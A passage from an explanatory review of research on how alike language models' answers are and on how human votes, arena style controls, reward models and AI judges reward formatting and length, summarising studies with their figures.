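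Pairs of answers with different ideas typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, but 20% of these pairs scored above 0.8 when the labels defined the ideas, and 32% did when the embedding groups defined them. A score above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two answers repeat one idea. Averages can also mislead because, as the dinner example shows, a model with two equally common ideas can pass the threshold too.

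Even so, Schaeffer and colleagues concede that pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often as the pairs of different ideas. They also repeated the within-model measurement on 15 newer models and got an average of 0.805, close to the original result.

Their examination of the time metaphors weakens the original description more than its main point. Claude Fable 5 read 750 metaphors from the newer models and recorded what each compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. Another 23 comparisons appeared in fewer than seven answers each. The percentages total more than 100 because some answers offered several metaphors. Weighting each comparison by its share gave an effective number of 6.2, much more than the two in the original description.

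But much of that long tail came from five models that tended to reply with a list of options. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, the river's share rose to 85.1% and the effective number fell to 1.9. In 2,150 answers from the original study, the river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. "Two clusters" was a poor description, but it understated how dominant the river was. Time was also an unusually favourable example, since it was among the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

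The figure of eight models in the top 50 answers is also hard to interpret. All 50 would come from one model if every model wrote in its own way, and from about 22 if the choice of model made no difference. Eight is closer to one, so the models are still fairly easy to tell apart on this test.

Jiang and colleagues do not appear to have published a separate reply to the critique. In a revised version of their paper, they describe the metaphors more cautiously, as forming two visually prominent regions, and argue less strongly that the remedy must come from training. They do not cite the critique, so the changes may have had another cause.

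### A comparison with people

Neither side had compared the models with people answering the same requests. The comparison matters because "time is a river" is one of the oldest metaphors, and a hundred people might well favour it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts but discarded the results because they suspected that chatbots had written most of them.

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, avoided this problem by using OpenAssistant, a collection of chats that volunteers wrote. They chose 390 requests in 13 languages, most with about three human answers, and had 23 open models answer each request 50 times.

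| Two answers to the same request come from | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model | 0.857 |
| Different models | 0.750 |
| Different people | 0.657 |

Comparing the first and last rows is partly unfair, because it sets one model against several people. Comparing different models with different people is fairer and still leaves a gap of 0.093. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 were more alike than people were. The other eight pairs all included one of two very small models, whose answers in languages other than English often became incoherent. Basque was the only language in which people's answers were more alike than the models' answers.

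Length could explain some of this, since the models' answers were about four times as long as people's. To check, Davey and colleagues cut every answer to 500 characters and compared the letter sequences that pairs of answers shared. Answers from the same model still overlapped about twice as much as answers from different people. They did not report this check for answers from different models, so similar length or a shared assistant style may account for part of the 0.093.

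Their results support both of the original claims, though the claim about different models is weaker than the name "hivemind" suggests. Answers from two different models were less similar than two answers from the same model, so a user who wants another idea will usually do better to ask a different model than to ask the same one again.

### Meaning and form

Another limitation of embedding similarity is that it reflects content much more than layout. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) therefore compared 25 measures in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*. These cover meaning, vocabulary, grammar, structure and style, including whether an answer has a heading or a stock opening.

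The first step was to find out what people notice when they compare answers. Eight people rated 90 pairs of answers on a five-point scale, with three raters for each pair. They rated overall similarity first and, a day later, rated meaning and form separately. Overall similarity was more strongly correlated with meaning (partial correlation 0.71), but it was also correlated with form when meaning was held constant (0.33).

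Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.42 with the ratings of meaning, but its correlation of 0.14 with the ratings of form was not statistically significant. InfoMatch, which uses the same embedding model but matches each sentence in one answer with the closest sentence in the other, had a correlation of 0.61 with the ratings of meaning. The ratings of form correlated best with a much simpler measure, whether both answers or neither used a list (0.59). The correlations were lower for differences in length (0.41) and the use of headings (0.39).

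One pair of answers explained what a linear graph is in mathematics. The first was long, with headings and bold labels, while the second was short and had a single list. Their embedding similarity was 0.85, but the raters gave them an average similarity of 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 for form. The answers also disagreed on the definition. The short one wrongly required every point to have two connections, which describes a loop, but then drew a line. The embedding score was presumably high because both answers covered the same topic in similar terms.

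The study may somewhat exaggerate the importance of lists. Qiu and colleagues edited some of the pairs to vary their headings, bullets and stock phrases, so the raters saw more contrasts in layout than they would in an ordinary sample. With only 90 pairs, the exact order of the measures is also uncertain. Still, the gap between 0.14 and 0.59 is large, so embeddings alone reveal very little about headings and bullets.

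### What current models share

Qiu and colleagues then applied the 25 measures to 18 models. They removed formatting instructions from the requests and discarded irrelevant or incomplete answers, which left 279 requests with at least 30 usable answers from each model. For every measure they calculated the average distance between answers from the same model (intra), between answers from different models (inter), and between random answers to any of the requests (random). A normalised score puts the measures on a common scale:

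$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{inter}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{intra}}}$$

A score of 1 means that two models differ no more than one model does from itself. A score of 0 means that their answers to the same request differ as much as random answers do. For embeddings, the calculation is:

$$N = \frac{0.895 - 0.176}{0.895 - 0.101} = \frac{0.719}{0.794} \approx 0.91$$

For stock openings, the distance is the share of pairs in which only one answer has such an opening:

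$$N = \frac{0.357 - 0.324}{0.357 - 0.068} = \frac{0.033}{0.289} \approx 0.11$$

The scores in the table differ slightly from these because the published distances are rounded.

| Measure | Same model | Different models | Random pair | *N* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Sentence matching (InfoMatch) | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| Whether there is a list | 0.072 | 0.161 | 0.368 | 0.700 |
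| Shared wording (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Whether there is a heading | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.242 |
| Whether there is a stock opening | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |
| Whether there is a stock closing | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 |

The models' answers were broadly similar in content but differed in wording. The models also tended to agree on when to use a list, with two models making different choices in only 16% of pairs, compared with 40% for headings. Each model was consistent with itself, so a user who repeated a request would see the same choice about headings nearly every time.

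The normalised score *N* needs careful interpretation at both ends of the scale. If a model begins every answer with "Certainly!", mixing up the requests hardly changes how often its openings differ from another model's. The random distance is then close to the distance between models, so *N* is close to 0. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this and treat *N* only as a ranking. The raw distances are better evidence that models have different habits, since answers from two models differ on openings almost five times as often as answers from the same model. Even that comparison ignores the choice of phrase, because "Great question!" and "Certainly!" both count as stock openings.

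The high *N* for embeddings has the same weakness that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised in the original study, because most random pairs are answers to unrelated requests. In the raw figures, however, answers from different models were 74% further apart than answers from the same model.

### Changes from 2024 to 2026

Embedding studies suggest that models are becoming more alike. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, using one answer from each model to each prompt. On a standard creativity test that involves finding unusual uses for everyday objects, the average distance between different companies' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the 100 requests from the hivemind study, it fell less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The decline appeared in all 1,000 repetitions of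 the analysis, each of which used a different selection of models.

Qiu and colleagues found the same trend in embeddings but not in most of their other measures. They followed five families of open models (Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, GLM and Granite), using one model per family per year from 2024 to 2026. In the table, a positive change means the families became less alike.

| Measure | Change in distance between models, 2024 to 2026 |
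|---|---|
| Embedding | −10.0% |
| Sentence matching (InfoMatch) | +9.6% |
| Shared wording (BLEU) | +1.2% |
| Whether there is a list | −39.8% |
| Density of lists | −21.1% |
| Length of answer | +31.5% |
| Range of vocabulary | +78.0% |
| Whether there is a stock opening | +85.1% |
| Whether there is a stock closing | +169.0% |

On many measures, answers from the same model became more alike over the same period, while different models became less alike. The distance between one model's answers changed significantly on 22 of the 25 measures and fell on 17 of them. The distance between models changed significantly on 21 measures and rose on 14 of them. For example, the typical difference in how common the words are fell from 0.097 to 0.080 between two answers from one model, but rose from 0.138 to 0.183 between models.

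This helps explain how users can find one chatbot increasingly predictable yet still tell it from its rivals. It also fits Druck's finding that most overused phrases belong to one company's models. The important exception is the use of lists, where models have converged strongly. Lists also best predicted how people judged form, so newer answers could look more alike at a glance even as their wording becomes more different.

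The evidence that the models' answers increasingly differ in content is weaker. Sentence matching showed a 9.6% rise in difference, and it agreed with human judgments of meaning better than whole-answer embeddings did, which is a reason to take the result seriously. But the models' answers also came to differ more in length, and a long answer will contain sentences with no close match in a short one. Some of the measured difference in content may therefore be extra detail.

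The sample of models is also small. Qiu and colleagues tested significance by resampling the requests, which shows that the trends would probably hold for other requests of the same kind, but not that they would hold for other models. With five families, a change in one company's practices could move the average considerably. The models' sizes and designs also changed between years. To generate so many answers, the researchers used fairly small models, so the trends may be different for the largest commercial chatbots.

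### Changes during training

To see where in training these patterns arise, Qiu and colleagues compared versions of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 saved after SFT, preference tuning with DPO, and RLVR, which rewards verifiably correct answers. They used the base models, which needed worked examples in the prompt, only as a rough reference.

Preference tuning with DPO accounted for most of the convergence between the two models after SFT. It reduced the embedding distance between them by nearly a third, from 0.252 to 0.172, and RLVR then reduced it only slightly, to 0.164. Sentence matching and shared wording also showed the models converging, so this result is firmer than the trend between 2024 and 2026, where embeddings and the finer measures of content disagreed.

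Many of each model's distinctive habits had already become pronounced during SFT, and preference tuning did not simply push both models into one format. By the end of RLVR, the two models differed even more often in whether they used headings, stock openings and stock closings, but less in how densely they used lists. The difference in their range of vocabulary grew during DPO and then shrank during RLVR.

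These results come from a single pair of models, and Qiu and colleagues cite other work which found that the stage at which variety falls depends on the training data. The Allen Institute for AI built both models, so shared preference data could explain some of their convergence in content. It would less easily explain why the models differed increasingly in their use of headings and stock phrases.

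## What people reward when they compare two answers

In large collections of human votes, people tend to choose the answer with more formatting, so preference tuning can reinforce heavy formatting. But researchers disagree about what this tendency means.

Suppose most people vote for the longer of the two answers about freezing rice. They may like the bullets because they can follow them while cooking, which would be a real preference for structure. They may instead be voting for the advice about the tray and the flat bags, in which case the bullets are a sign of quality only because they happen to come with better advice. Or they may be biased by the layout, which could make the answer look more thorough than it is and win votes from people whom the short answer would have served just as well.

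Votes alone can't show whether people chose an answer for its formatting or its content. Heavily formatted answers could win 54% of comparisons because voters ignored layout and those answers had the better content 54% of the time. They could also win 54% if the content were always equally good, 8% of voters always chose the formatted answer and the rest chose at random. In the second case, the votes also wouldn't show whether the formatting helped that 8% or merely impressed them.

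### Style control

Much of the evidence comes from arenas, which are websites where a user types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. The best known started as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and is now just Arena. It ranks models with the same Bradley-Terry formula that reward models use, except that each score belongs to a chatbot instead of a single answer. Style control adds terms for differences in presentation:

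$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f\,\Delta_f\right)$$

Here β is the strength of each model, Δ is the difference between the two answers in a feature *f*, such as the number of bold phrases, and γ is the weight of that feature in the votes. The calculation estimates all the strengths and weights together. If a model wins mainly when its answers are longer, the weight for length accounts for part of its success, which lowers its β. Ranking the models by β then estimates how they would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

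*Does style matter?* (LMSYS, 2024) gave the first estimate for Chatbot Arena of how much length and formatting affect votes. It divided each difference between two answers by their total, so 20 extra tokens count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Length had by far the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. Between equally strong models, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of the time, while the same advantage in bold text would hardly matter. When LMSYS left length out, the weights for lists and bold text roughly tripled, because long answers also tend to have more formatting.

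After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. But the adjusted ranking still doesn't measure substance alone. As LMSYS acknowledged, a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and more accurate, so controlling for length can also remove some of the credit for good reasoning. In 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added controls for emoji and emotional tone. These have the same problem, since LMArena noted that a positive tone may accompany a better answer.

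### The French Compar:IA votes

The most detailed study of how formatting relates to votes is *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026). It analysed 137,113 French-language votes on 116 models, leaving out ties, from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government opened in October 2024. It measured only the text on the screen when the user voted. The table shows how much the odds of winning rise when an answer has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival.

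| Feature | On its own | With other formatting included | With length and language also included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

In an even match, a 19% rise in odds, to 1.19 to 1, lifts the chance of winning from 50% to about 54%. An 11% rise lifts it to about 53%. Such an advantage is easy to miss in a single vote, but it can add up in a ranking or a training run, which combines thousands of votes.

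The last column uses the 127,092 votes for which every measurement was available. The smaller sample does not explain the drop for bold text, since the figure for formatting alone in those votes was 20.4%. Bold text loses nearly half its apparent effect because it tends to appear in longer answers. The estimate for lists is no longer statistically significant, but voters may still care about lists. When several features usually appear together, the data contain little information about how much each one contributes.

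Length itself raised an answer's odds of winning by 8.3% in the full model. The effect was much larger when voters compared shorter answers (44.6%) than longer ones (6.3%), which suggests that they want an answer to be long enough and care less about additional length. This is consistent with length partly indicating completeness.

Varied vocabulary had a larger effect than any kind of formatting in the full model. Zilinskas and colleagues measured the share of different words in each stretch of 50 words, so that an answer's length would hardly affect the result. An increase of one standard deviation in this measure raised an answer's odds of winning by 16.8%. Voters therefore seem to reward varied wording within an answer, although specialised terms would also raise the measure.

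Bold text raised the odds of winning by 30.1% when people voted after a single exchange, but by only 7.4% when they voted after two or more. The effect of vocabulary variety changed little, from 16.2% to 13.7% in the full model. Perhaps bold text helps most when voters have little else to go on, and matters less once they have seen how a model handles corrections. But users choose whether to continue, and those who do may have different requests or have received better first answers. Only about 11% of votes came from these longer conversations.

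The effects also varied by type of request. Bold text raised the odds by 38.9% for advice and 34.7% for summaries. For translations the estimate was negative (−11.8%), but too uncertain to rule out no effect. Code blocks helped in programming requests and hurt slightly in writing requests, which may explain why their overall effect was close to zero. This pattern suggests that people judge whether formatting suits the task more than they favor it in general. The evidence is tentative because Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the requests by keyword, had not validated that method, and left about a third of requests unclassified.

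### Do adjusted rankings measure ability better?

The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, while the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. Compar:IA's public leaderboard applies its own style control by default. On 27 July 2026, that control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

Many people would find the adjusted order more believable, but that only shows it matches what they already thought. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore compared the research rankings with tests that don't depend on votes. The broadest was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covered 38 of the models. Its correlation was 0.72 with the raw ranking, 0.70 with the ranking adjusted for formatting and 0.64 with the fully adjusted ranking. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks,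 but none of the differences was statistically clear.

The results don't support the idea that style control recovers a truer ranking. If formatting had only distracted voters from the better model, removing its influence should have brought the ranking closer to measured ability, and the results don't show that it did. They are too imprecise to rule out a small improvement, and most of the benchmarks cover only 10 to 17 of the models. The benchmarks also test whether a model can solve hard problems, which is weak evidence of whether it can explain a tenancy agreement clearly.

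### Accuracy and differences in taste

Another approach is to compare equally accurate answers. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) used an AI judge to score the accuracy of both answers in each of 128,317 Arena votes from 2024 and 2025. They then estimated the effect of each style feature, holding accuracy and model identity constant.

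On average, voters had only a weak preference for formatting. One standard deviation more bold text would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to between 51% and 52%, and headings and lists had even smaller effects. Adding a table raised it to 54%. Length mattered far more. An answer one standard deviation longer won 60% of the time, while a perfectly accurate answer beat one that scored 7 out of 10 for accuracy only 57% of the time. Voters did punish serious errors, since an answer that scored 7 beat one that scored 3 in 73% of cases.

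This weakens the explanation that long answers win only because they are more accurate. It doesn't show that the preference for length is a bias, because the judge ignored completeness and helpfulness, and a longer answer may cover more of what the user needed. The accuracy scores were also imperfect. In 81% of cases, a second AI judge agreed with the first on whether an answer's accuracy was low, medium or high.

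In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to compare deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. This is direct evidence of bias, at least for grammar, because few readers would knowingly prefer factual errors to grammatical mistakes. The result for length is less clear-cut, since an answer that is too short may be missing something important.

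The small averages also hide much disagreement among users. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 46% of users dislike emoji and 42% prefer answers without tables, even though both features help slightly on average. Their figures imply that about two in five users would prefer less bold text. Only 9% prefer shorter answers. A chatbot tuned on the average vote could therefore add formatting even for the large minority who would prefer not to have it.

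Some of this disagreement may come from the same person wanting different things at different times. Arena links few votes to the same user, and most of those come from one sitting, so Fradkin and colleagues couldn't separate lasting tastes from passing ones. Either way, the average vote is a poor guide to how an individual answer should look.

### What people say they value

One way to look for a bias is to compare what people say they want with what they reward. PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, records both. Participants first rated the importance of qualities such as factuality, creativity and helpfulness, though the survey did not ask about length or formatting. They then held several conversations in which up to four models answered the same opening request, and scored each answer from 1 to 100.

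Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed 29,347 answers rated by 1,396 of these people. Of the features they measured, length was the most strongly linked to the ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, and one with more lists and headings scored 1.93 points higher. Refusals and phrases such as "as an AI" lowered the score by 2.14 points. The best and worst answers to the same request were typically 52 points apart, so none of these features alone determined the ratings.

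Much of the apparent gap between the qualities people say they value and the answers they rate highly may come from crude measures of what people meant. Chen and colleagues chose a measurable feature to represent each quality, such as the frequency of numbers and names for factuality. On average, people who said a quality mattered more to them did not reward its feature noticeably more. But they did give higher ratings to models that other participants had perceived as strong in that quality.

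Participants in the study by Chen and colleagues perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, and answers with lists and headings as more helpful and creative. Someone who wants a factual answer may therefore reward a long one. The researchers did not independently check whether the longer answers were more factual, so it is unclear whether this is a mistake.

People's specific requests were a better guide to their ratings than their general priorities. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings. A simple text search found requests for shorter answers from 7% of participants and for longer answers from 24%, but it missed most of the requests that a human reader found. The demand for more detail makes sense because half the answers had 57 words or fewer. It is much weaker evidence of what people want from current chatbots,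 whose answers are often several hundred words long.

Doctors and other clinicians also favour some formatting. For *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,571 votes from clinicians who compared answers to their own medical questions. Bold text and lists had a statistically significant effect on the votes, but length did not when the analysis also included formatting. The rankings of the 12 models with and without style control were very similar, with a correlation of 0.96.

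Clinicians gave reasons for 153 of these votes. About a third mentioned depth and detail, about a fifth mentioned accuracy, and one clinician praised a model that "breaks out the information more clearly and uses better formatting." This suggests that at least some experts knowingly prefer structure. The reasons are weaker evidence of what caused the votes, because Chen and colleagues found that people's reasons matched the qualities they perceived much better than they matched the measurable features of the text.

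### Traits that votes encourage

Counting bold phrases and headings leaves out traits such as confidence or a closing question. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, had an AI model compare the two answers in each pair and decide which one showed more of a given trait. They then calculated how well these choices matched the human votes:

$$\text{strength} = \kappa \times \text{relevance}$$

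Relevance is the share of pairs in which one answer clearly shows more of the trait. The other term, κ, measures how much the trait agrees with the votes beyond chance, from −1 to 1. If the answers differed in structure in 80% of pairs and voters chose the more structured one in 60% of those, κ would be 0.2 and the strength would be 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

The results for 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena in mid-2024 were close to this example.

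| Trait of the answer | Strength |
|---|---|
| More structured formatting | 0.17 |
| More verbose | 0.16 |
| More factually correct | 0.11 |
| More examples | 0.10 |
| More confident statements | 0.10 |
| Ends with a follow-up question | −0.03 |
| Admits limitations or uncertainty more | −0.05 |
| More concise | −0.09 |

The table shows which traits correlate with winning across a whole set of votes, but like the other studies of votes, it can't show that a trait caused the win. It also doesn't show that voters care more about formatting than about facts. Two answers often differ in layout while both are correct, so accuracy can't decide between them. An AI judge can also recognise a heading more reliably than a subtle error.

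The negative figure for follow-up questions is an exception. Voters slightly preferred answers without them, even though closing questions are among the most familiar chatbot habits. If this holds for other collections of votes, the habit must have another source, such as example answers or a company's own choices.

Findeis and colleagues also compared experts with non-experts in MultiPref, a set of 10,000 conversations with several judgments each. Both groups favoured structured formatting, with strengths of about 0.22 for experts and 0.26 for non-experts. For verbosity, the strengths were about 0.31 and 0.37, a somewhat larger difference. Hiring more knowledgeable raters would thus weaken the reward for long, structured answers but not remove it.

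In an extreme case, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick in Chatbot Arena in April 2025 that differed from the version it released to the public. LMArena later said that Meta should have made clear it was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). When Findeis and colleagues compared the two versions' answers to the same prompts, the arena version was more verbose and used more bold and italic text in almost every pair. It was also much more enthusiastic. We can't tell from one model which of these traits won votes, but the model had all of them after Meta tuned it for human preference.

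### What a quick vote leaves out

Voting in an arena differs from ordinary use. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, write that visitors may enter short prompts to test the models instead of doing real work, and that some may vote without reading both answers. They also warn that a comparison can miss qualities that are hard to compare side by side, such as completeness and long-term usefulness. Voters see headings immediately but may not notice that a recipe is missing a step until they try to cook it.

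Repetition is even harder to capture with votes. In the style-control formula, the result depends only on the two answers being compared, so a model that starts every answer with the same kind of heading can gain a small advantage each time without losing anything for being predictable. A person who would tire of the heading after a week sees it once, without knowing which model wrote it. Voters could therefore keep rewarding a template even if none of them wanted a chatbot that always used it. The same applies to ideas, because someone who sees "time is a river" once has no reason to mark it down for being the model's usual metaphor.

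Some platforms come closer to normal use. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), the platform's users compare answers in the middle of ordinary chats, and the interface then encourages them to continue with the model they chose. This should reduce the number of artificial test questions. But each vote still compares two answers at one moment, so it gives only indirect evidence about how people feel after months with the same chatbot.

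People may also vote on a text before they know whether it serves its purpose. Someone who asks for a cover letter usually judges it in a chat window, before an employer has seen it. In the French votes on writing requests, bold text raised the odds of winning by 15.1% and emoji raised them by 11.5%. Some of those texts were probably social media posts, where emoji are normal. Others may have been letters or reports from which the user had to remove the formatting after voting, so the votes would not reflect that extra work.

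An experiment could settle part of the question by showing people the same words with and without formatting. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run such randomised trials, and two years later Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for one. If people preferred the formatted version, better content could not be the reason, but the result would not show whether the formatting had helped them or just impressed them.

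To find that out, researchers would have to measure what happens after the vote, such as how quickly readers find a fact, what they remember and whether they delete the bullets before using the text. Research on teaching materials gives some reason to expect formatting to help. A meta-analysis cited by Zilinskas and colleagues combined 103 studies with 12,201 participants and found that headings, emphasis and similar cues improved learning on average. Those cues pointed readers to the most important material, which a bold label on every bullet can't do.

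## How reward models and automatic judges treat formatting

A reward model can turn a mild preference among voters into an almost automatic one. Suppose people choose a bulleted answer about freezing rice over a plain one 65% of the time, purely because of the bullets. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that has learned this preference exactly will score the bulleted answer ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62 points, above the plain one. That gap correctly reflects how often people choose each answer, but a developer who uses the scores to pick the higher-scoring answer will get the bulleted one every time.

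Format bias is a judge's preference for lists, bold text, headings or emoji when the content is the same. Most tests measure how often the formatted version scores higher, but not by how much. A result of 90% can therefore come from a large bias or a small but consistent one.

### Formatting in preference data

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) traced formatting from preference data through reward models to tuned chatbots. They first counted how often each format appeared in winning and losing answers in four datasets. Each cell of the table gives the figure for winning answers first.

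| Dataset | Who chose | With bold text | With a list | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 7.6% / 4.5% | 38.8% / 31.7% | 192 / 160 |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 42.8% / 16.8% | 61.7% / 50.0% | 325 / 239 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 3.2% / 2.6% | 34.5% / 27.9% | 198 / 175 |
| RLHFlow | Mixed | 2.4% / 1.7% | 15.0% / 10.8% | 167 / 140 |

The winning answers were longer and more heavily formatted in every dataset. The gap for bold text in AlpacaEval is very large but hard to interpret, because AlpacaEval compares 258 models with the same set of GPT-4 answers. If those answers usually win, any feature they share will be common among the winners, whether or not it affects the judge's choices.

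In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following separately, and the final choice depended on the average rating. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this made the judge less sensitive to format. The small gap for bold text supports this explanation, but the gap for lists (6.6 points) is nearly as large as in the human votes (7.2).

### The same words with and without formatting

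To separate format from content, Zhang and colleagues took answers that used a particular format, removed it, and had several judges compare the two versions. They made 200 pairs for each format. A judge that ignored formatting would choose the formatted version about 50% of the time, with a tie counting as half a win.

| Judge | Type | Bold | List | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | General chatbot used as a judge | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
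| Skywork-Critic | Language model tuned to judge | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% |
| Pairwise model | Model that compares two answers | 97.0% | 93.5% | 70.5% |
| FsfairX | Standard reward model | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% |
| ArmoRM | Reward model that rates several qualities | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| OffsetBias | FsfairX retrained to reduce other biases | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% |

All six favoured bold text but disagreed sharply about emoji, so they don't simply reward decoration. With 200 pairs, the margin of error is up to about seven points, and ArmoRM's results for lists and emoji are consistent with no preference. OffsetBias shows that reducing some biases can make another worse. Its training data targeted other faults, and its preference for bold text fell, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

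GPT-4 Turbo's result for bold text is especially good evidence of bias because the model could declare a tie, but did so in only 19% of pairs and chose the bold version in 80%. The standard reward models almost never give two answers exactly the same score, so even a trivial difference counts as a win. The results for lists need more caution because an answer written as a list may read awkwardly without its bullets, and a judge could reasonably prefer the original.

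Formatting can also outweigh a difference in content. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asked how long a shadow a 60-metre building casts when the sun is 22° above the horizon. Two answers correctly gave about 148.5 metres, and GPT-4 preferred the one with the more rigorous working. When the researchers added bold text to the other answer, GPT-4 preferred that one. They chose the example to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

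### How a reward model learns a format

A reward model needs very few examples to learn a format bias. Zhang and colleagues first removed every UltraFeedback pair that contained bold text or lists. They then added pairs in which the two answers had the same words and the formatted one always won. The table shows how often the resulting reward models scored a formatted version above its plain copy.

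| Share of added pairs | Bold version wins | List version wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The unfiltered dataset had 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% was at most about 500 pairs. These few pairs have a strong effect because the two answers in each differ only in format, and training can fit them only by giving the format a higher score. The filtered data also contained no formatted answers that lost. In ordinary preference data many formatted answers lose, so the same number of biased pairs would probably matter less.

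Formatting is easy for a model to detect. *SteerRM* (2026) found an internal feature of a reward model that responds to the double asterisks around bold text, in texts as different as staff introductions and property listings. Similar features appear in the early layers of other reward models.

A reward model can also learn to favour a format that suits some requests but not others. In *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Shi and colleagues point out that training depends only on the difference in score between two answers to the same request, so it doesn't correct a bonus shared by all answers to that request. Because the model processes the request and answer together, it may attach that bonus to the answers' common format. An answer laid out like an academic paper could then score well even when the user wanted a short brief.

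In one example, a user wanted an advertising phrase about healthy eating. A standard reward model scored a technology article at −3.01 and an advertisement at −3.15, so it ranked the article higher. Another version, which learned to estimate each request's typical score separately, ranked the advertisement first. One example can't show how common the problem is, but the mechanism could help explain why chatbots use a familiar layout when nobody asked for it.

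### Do people share the preference?

A reward model that favours lists may simply have learned that people like them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing models' preferences with people's on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one of five features: length, structure, jargon, vagueness or flattery.

The researchers used 100 questions for each feature. GPT-4o answered each question, then rewrote its answer to exaggerate the feature, for example by turning a sentence about the benefits of exercise into a numbered list. It then rewrote the exaggerated version to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so that any side effects of rewriting would be similar in both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

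Let *s* be a model's score, *R′* the version with more of the feature and *R* the version with less. The skew is the share of pairs in which the model favours *R′*:

$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[s(R'_i) > s(R_i)\right]$$

Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model and the human majority disagree:

$$\text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big|\,\mathbb{1}\left[s(R'_i) > s(R_i)\right] - \mathbb{1}\left[\text{people prefer } R'_i\right]\Big|$$

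A model can have the same skew as people and still be miscalibrated. If the model picks the list in five pairs out of ten and people pick it in the other five, both have a skew of 50%, but miscalibration is 100% because they disagree on every pair.

Across the five features, miscalibration averaged 39.4% for four reward models built on the same preference data. It exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness but was about 15% for structure, the lowest of the five. The models scored the structured version higher in 89.5% of pairs, and people preferred it about as often, which suggests that the models' preference for lists reflects a human one.

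However, this agreement is only weak evidence that the models recognise the questions for which people would rather have prose. Two judges who each picked the list 89.5% of the time, without looking at the question, would disagree in about 19% of pairs, which is only slightly worse than the 15% miscalibration.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one answer in a pair was structured, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The reward models' higher rate of 89.5% does not necessarily mean that they exaggerated the annotators' preference. A model that had learned the average human preference exactly would pick the structured version of two otherwise identical answers every time. The 65.5% may also partly reflect better content in the structured answers.

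People's strong preference for structure in the rewritten pairs is surprising, because formatting gave only a slight advantage in the French votes that Zilinskas and colleagues analysed. One likely reason is that the rewritten answers differed in little else, so the format stood out. The instructions also told annotators to "pay close attention to the content and formatting", which may have encouraged them to reward structure.

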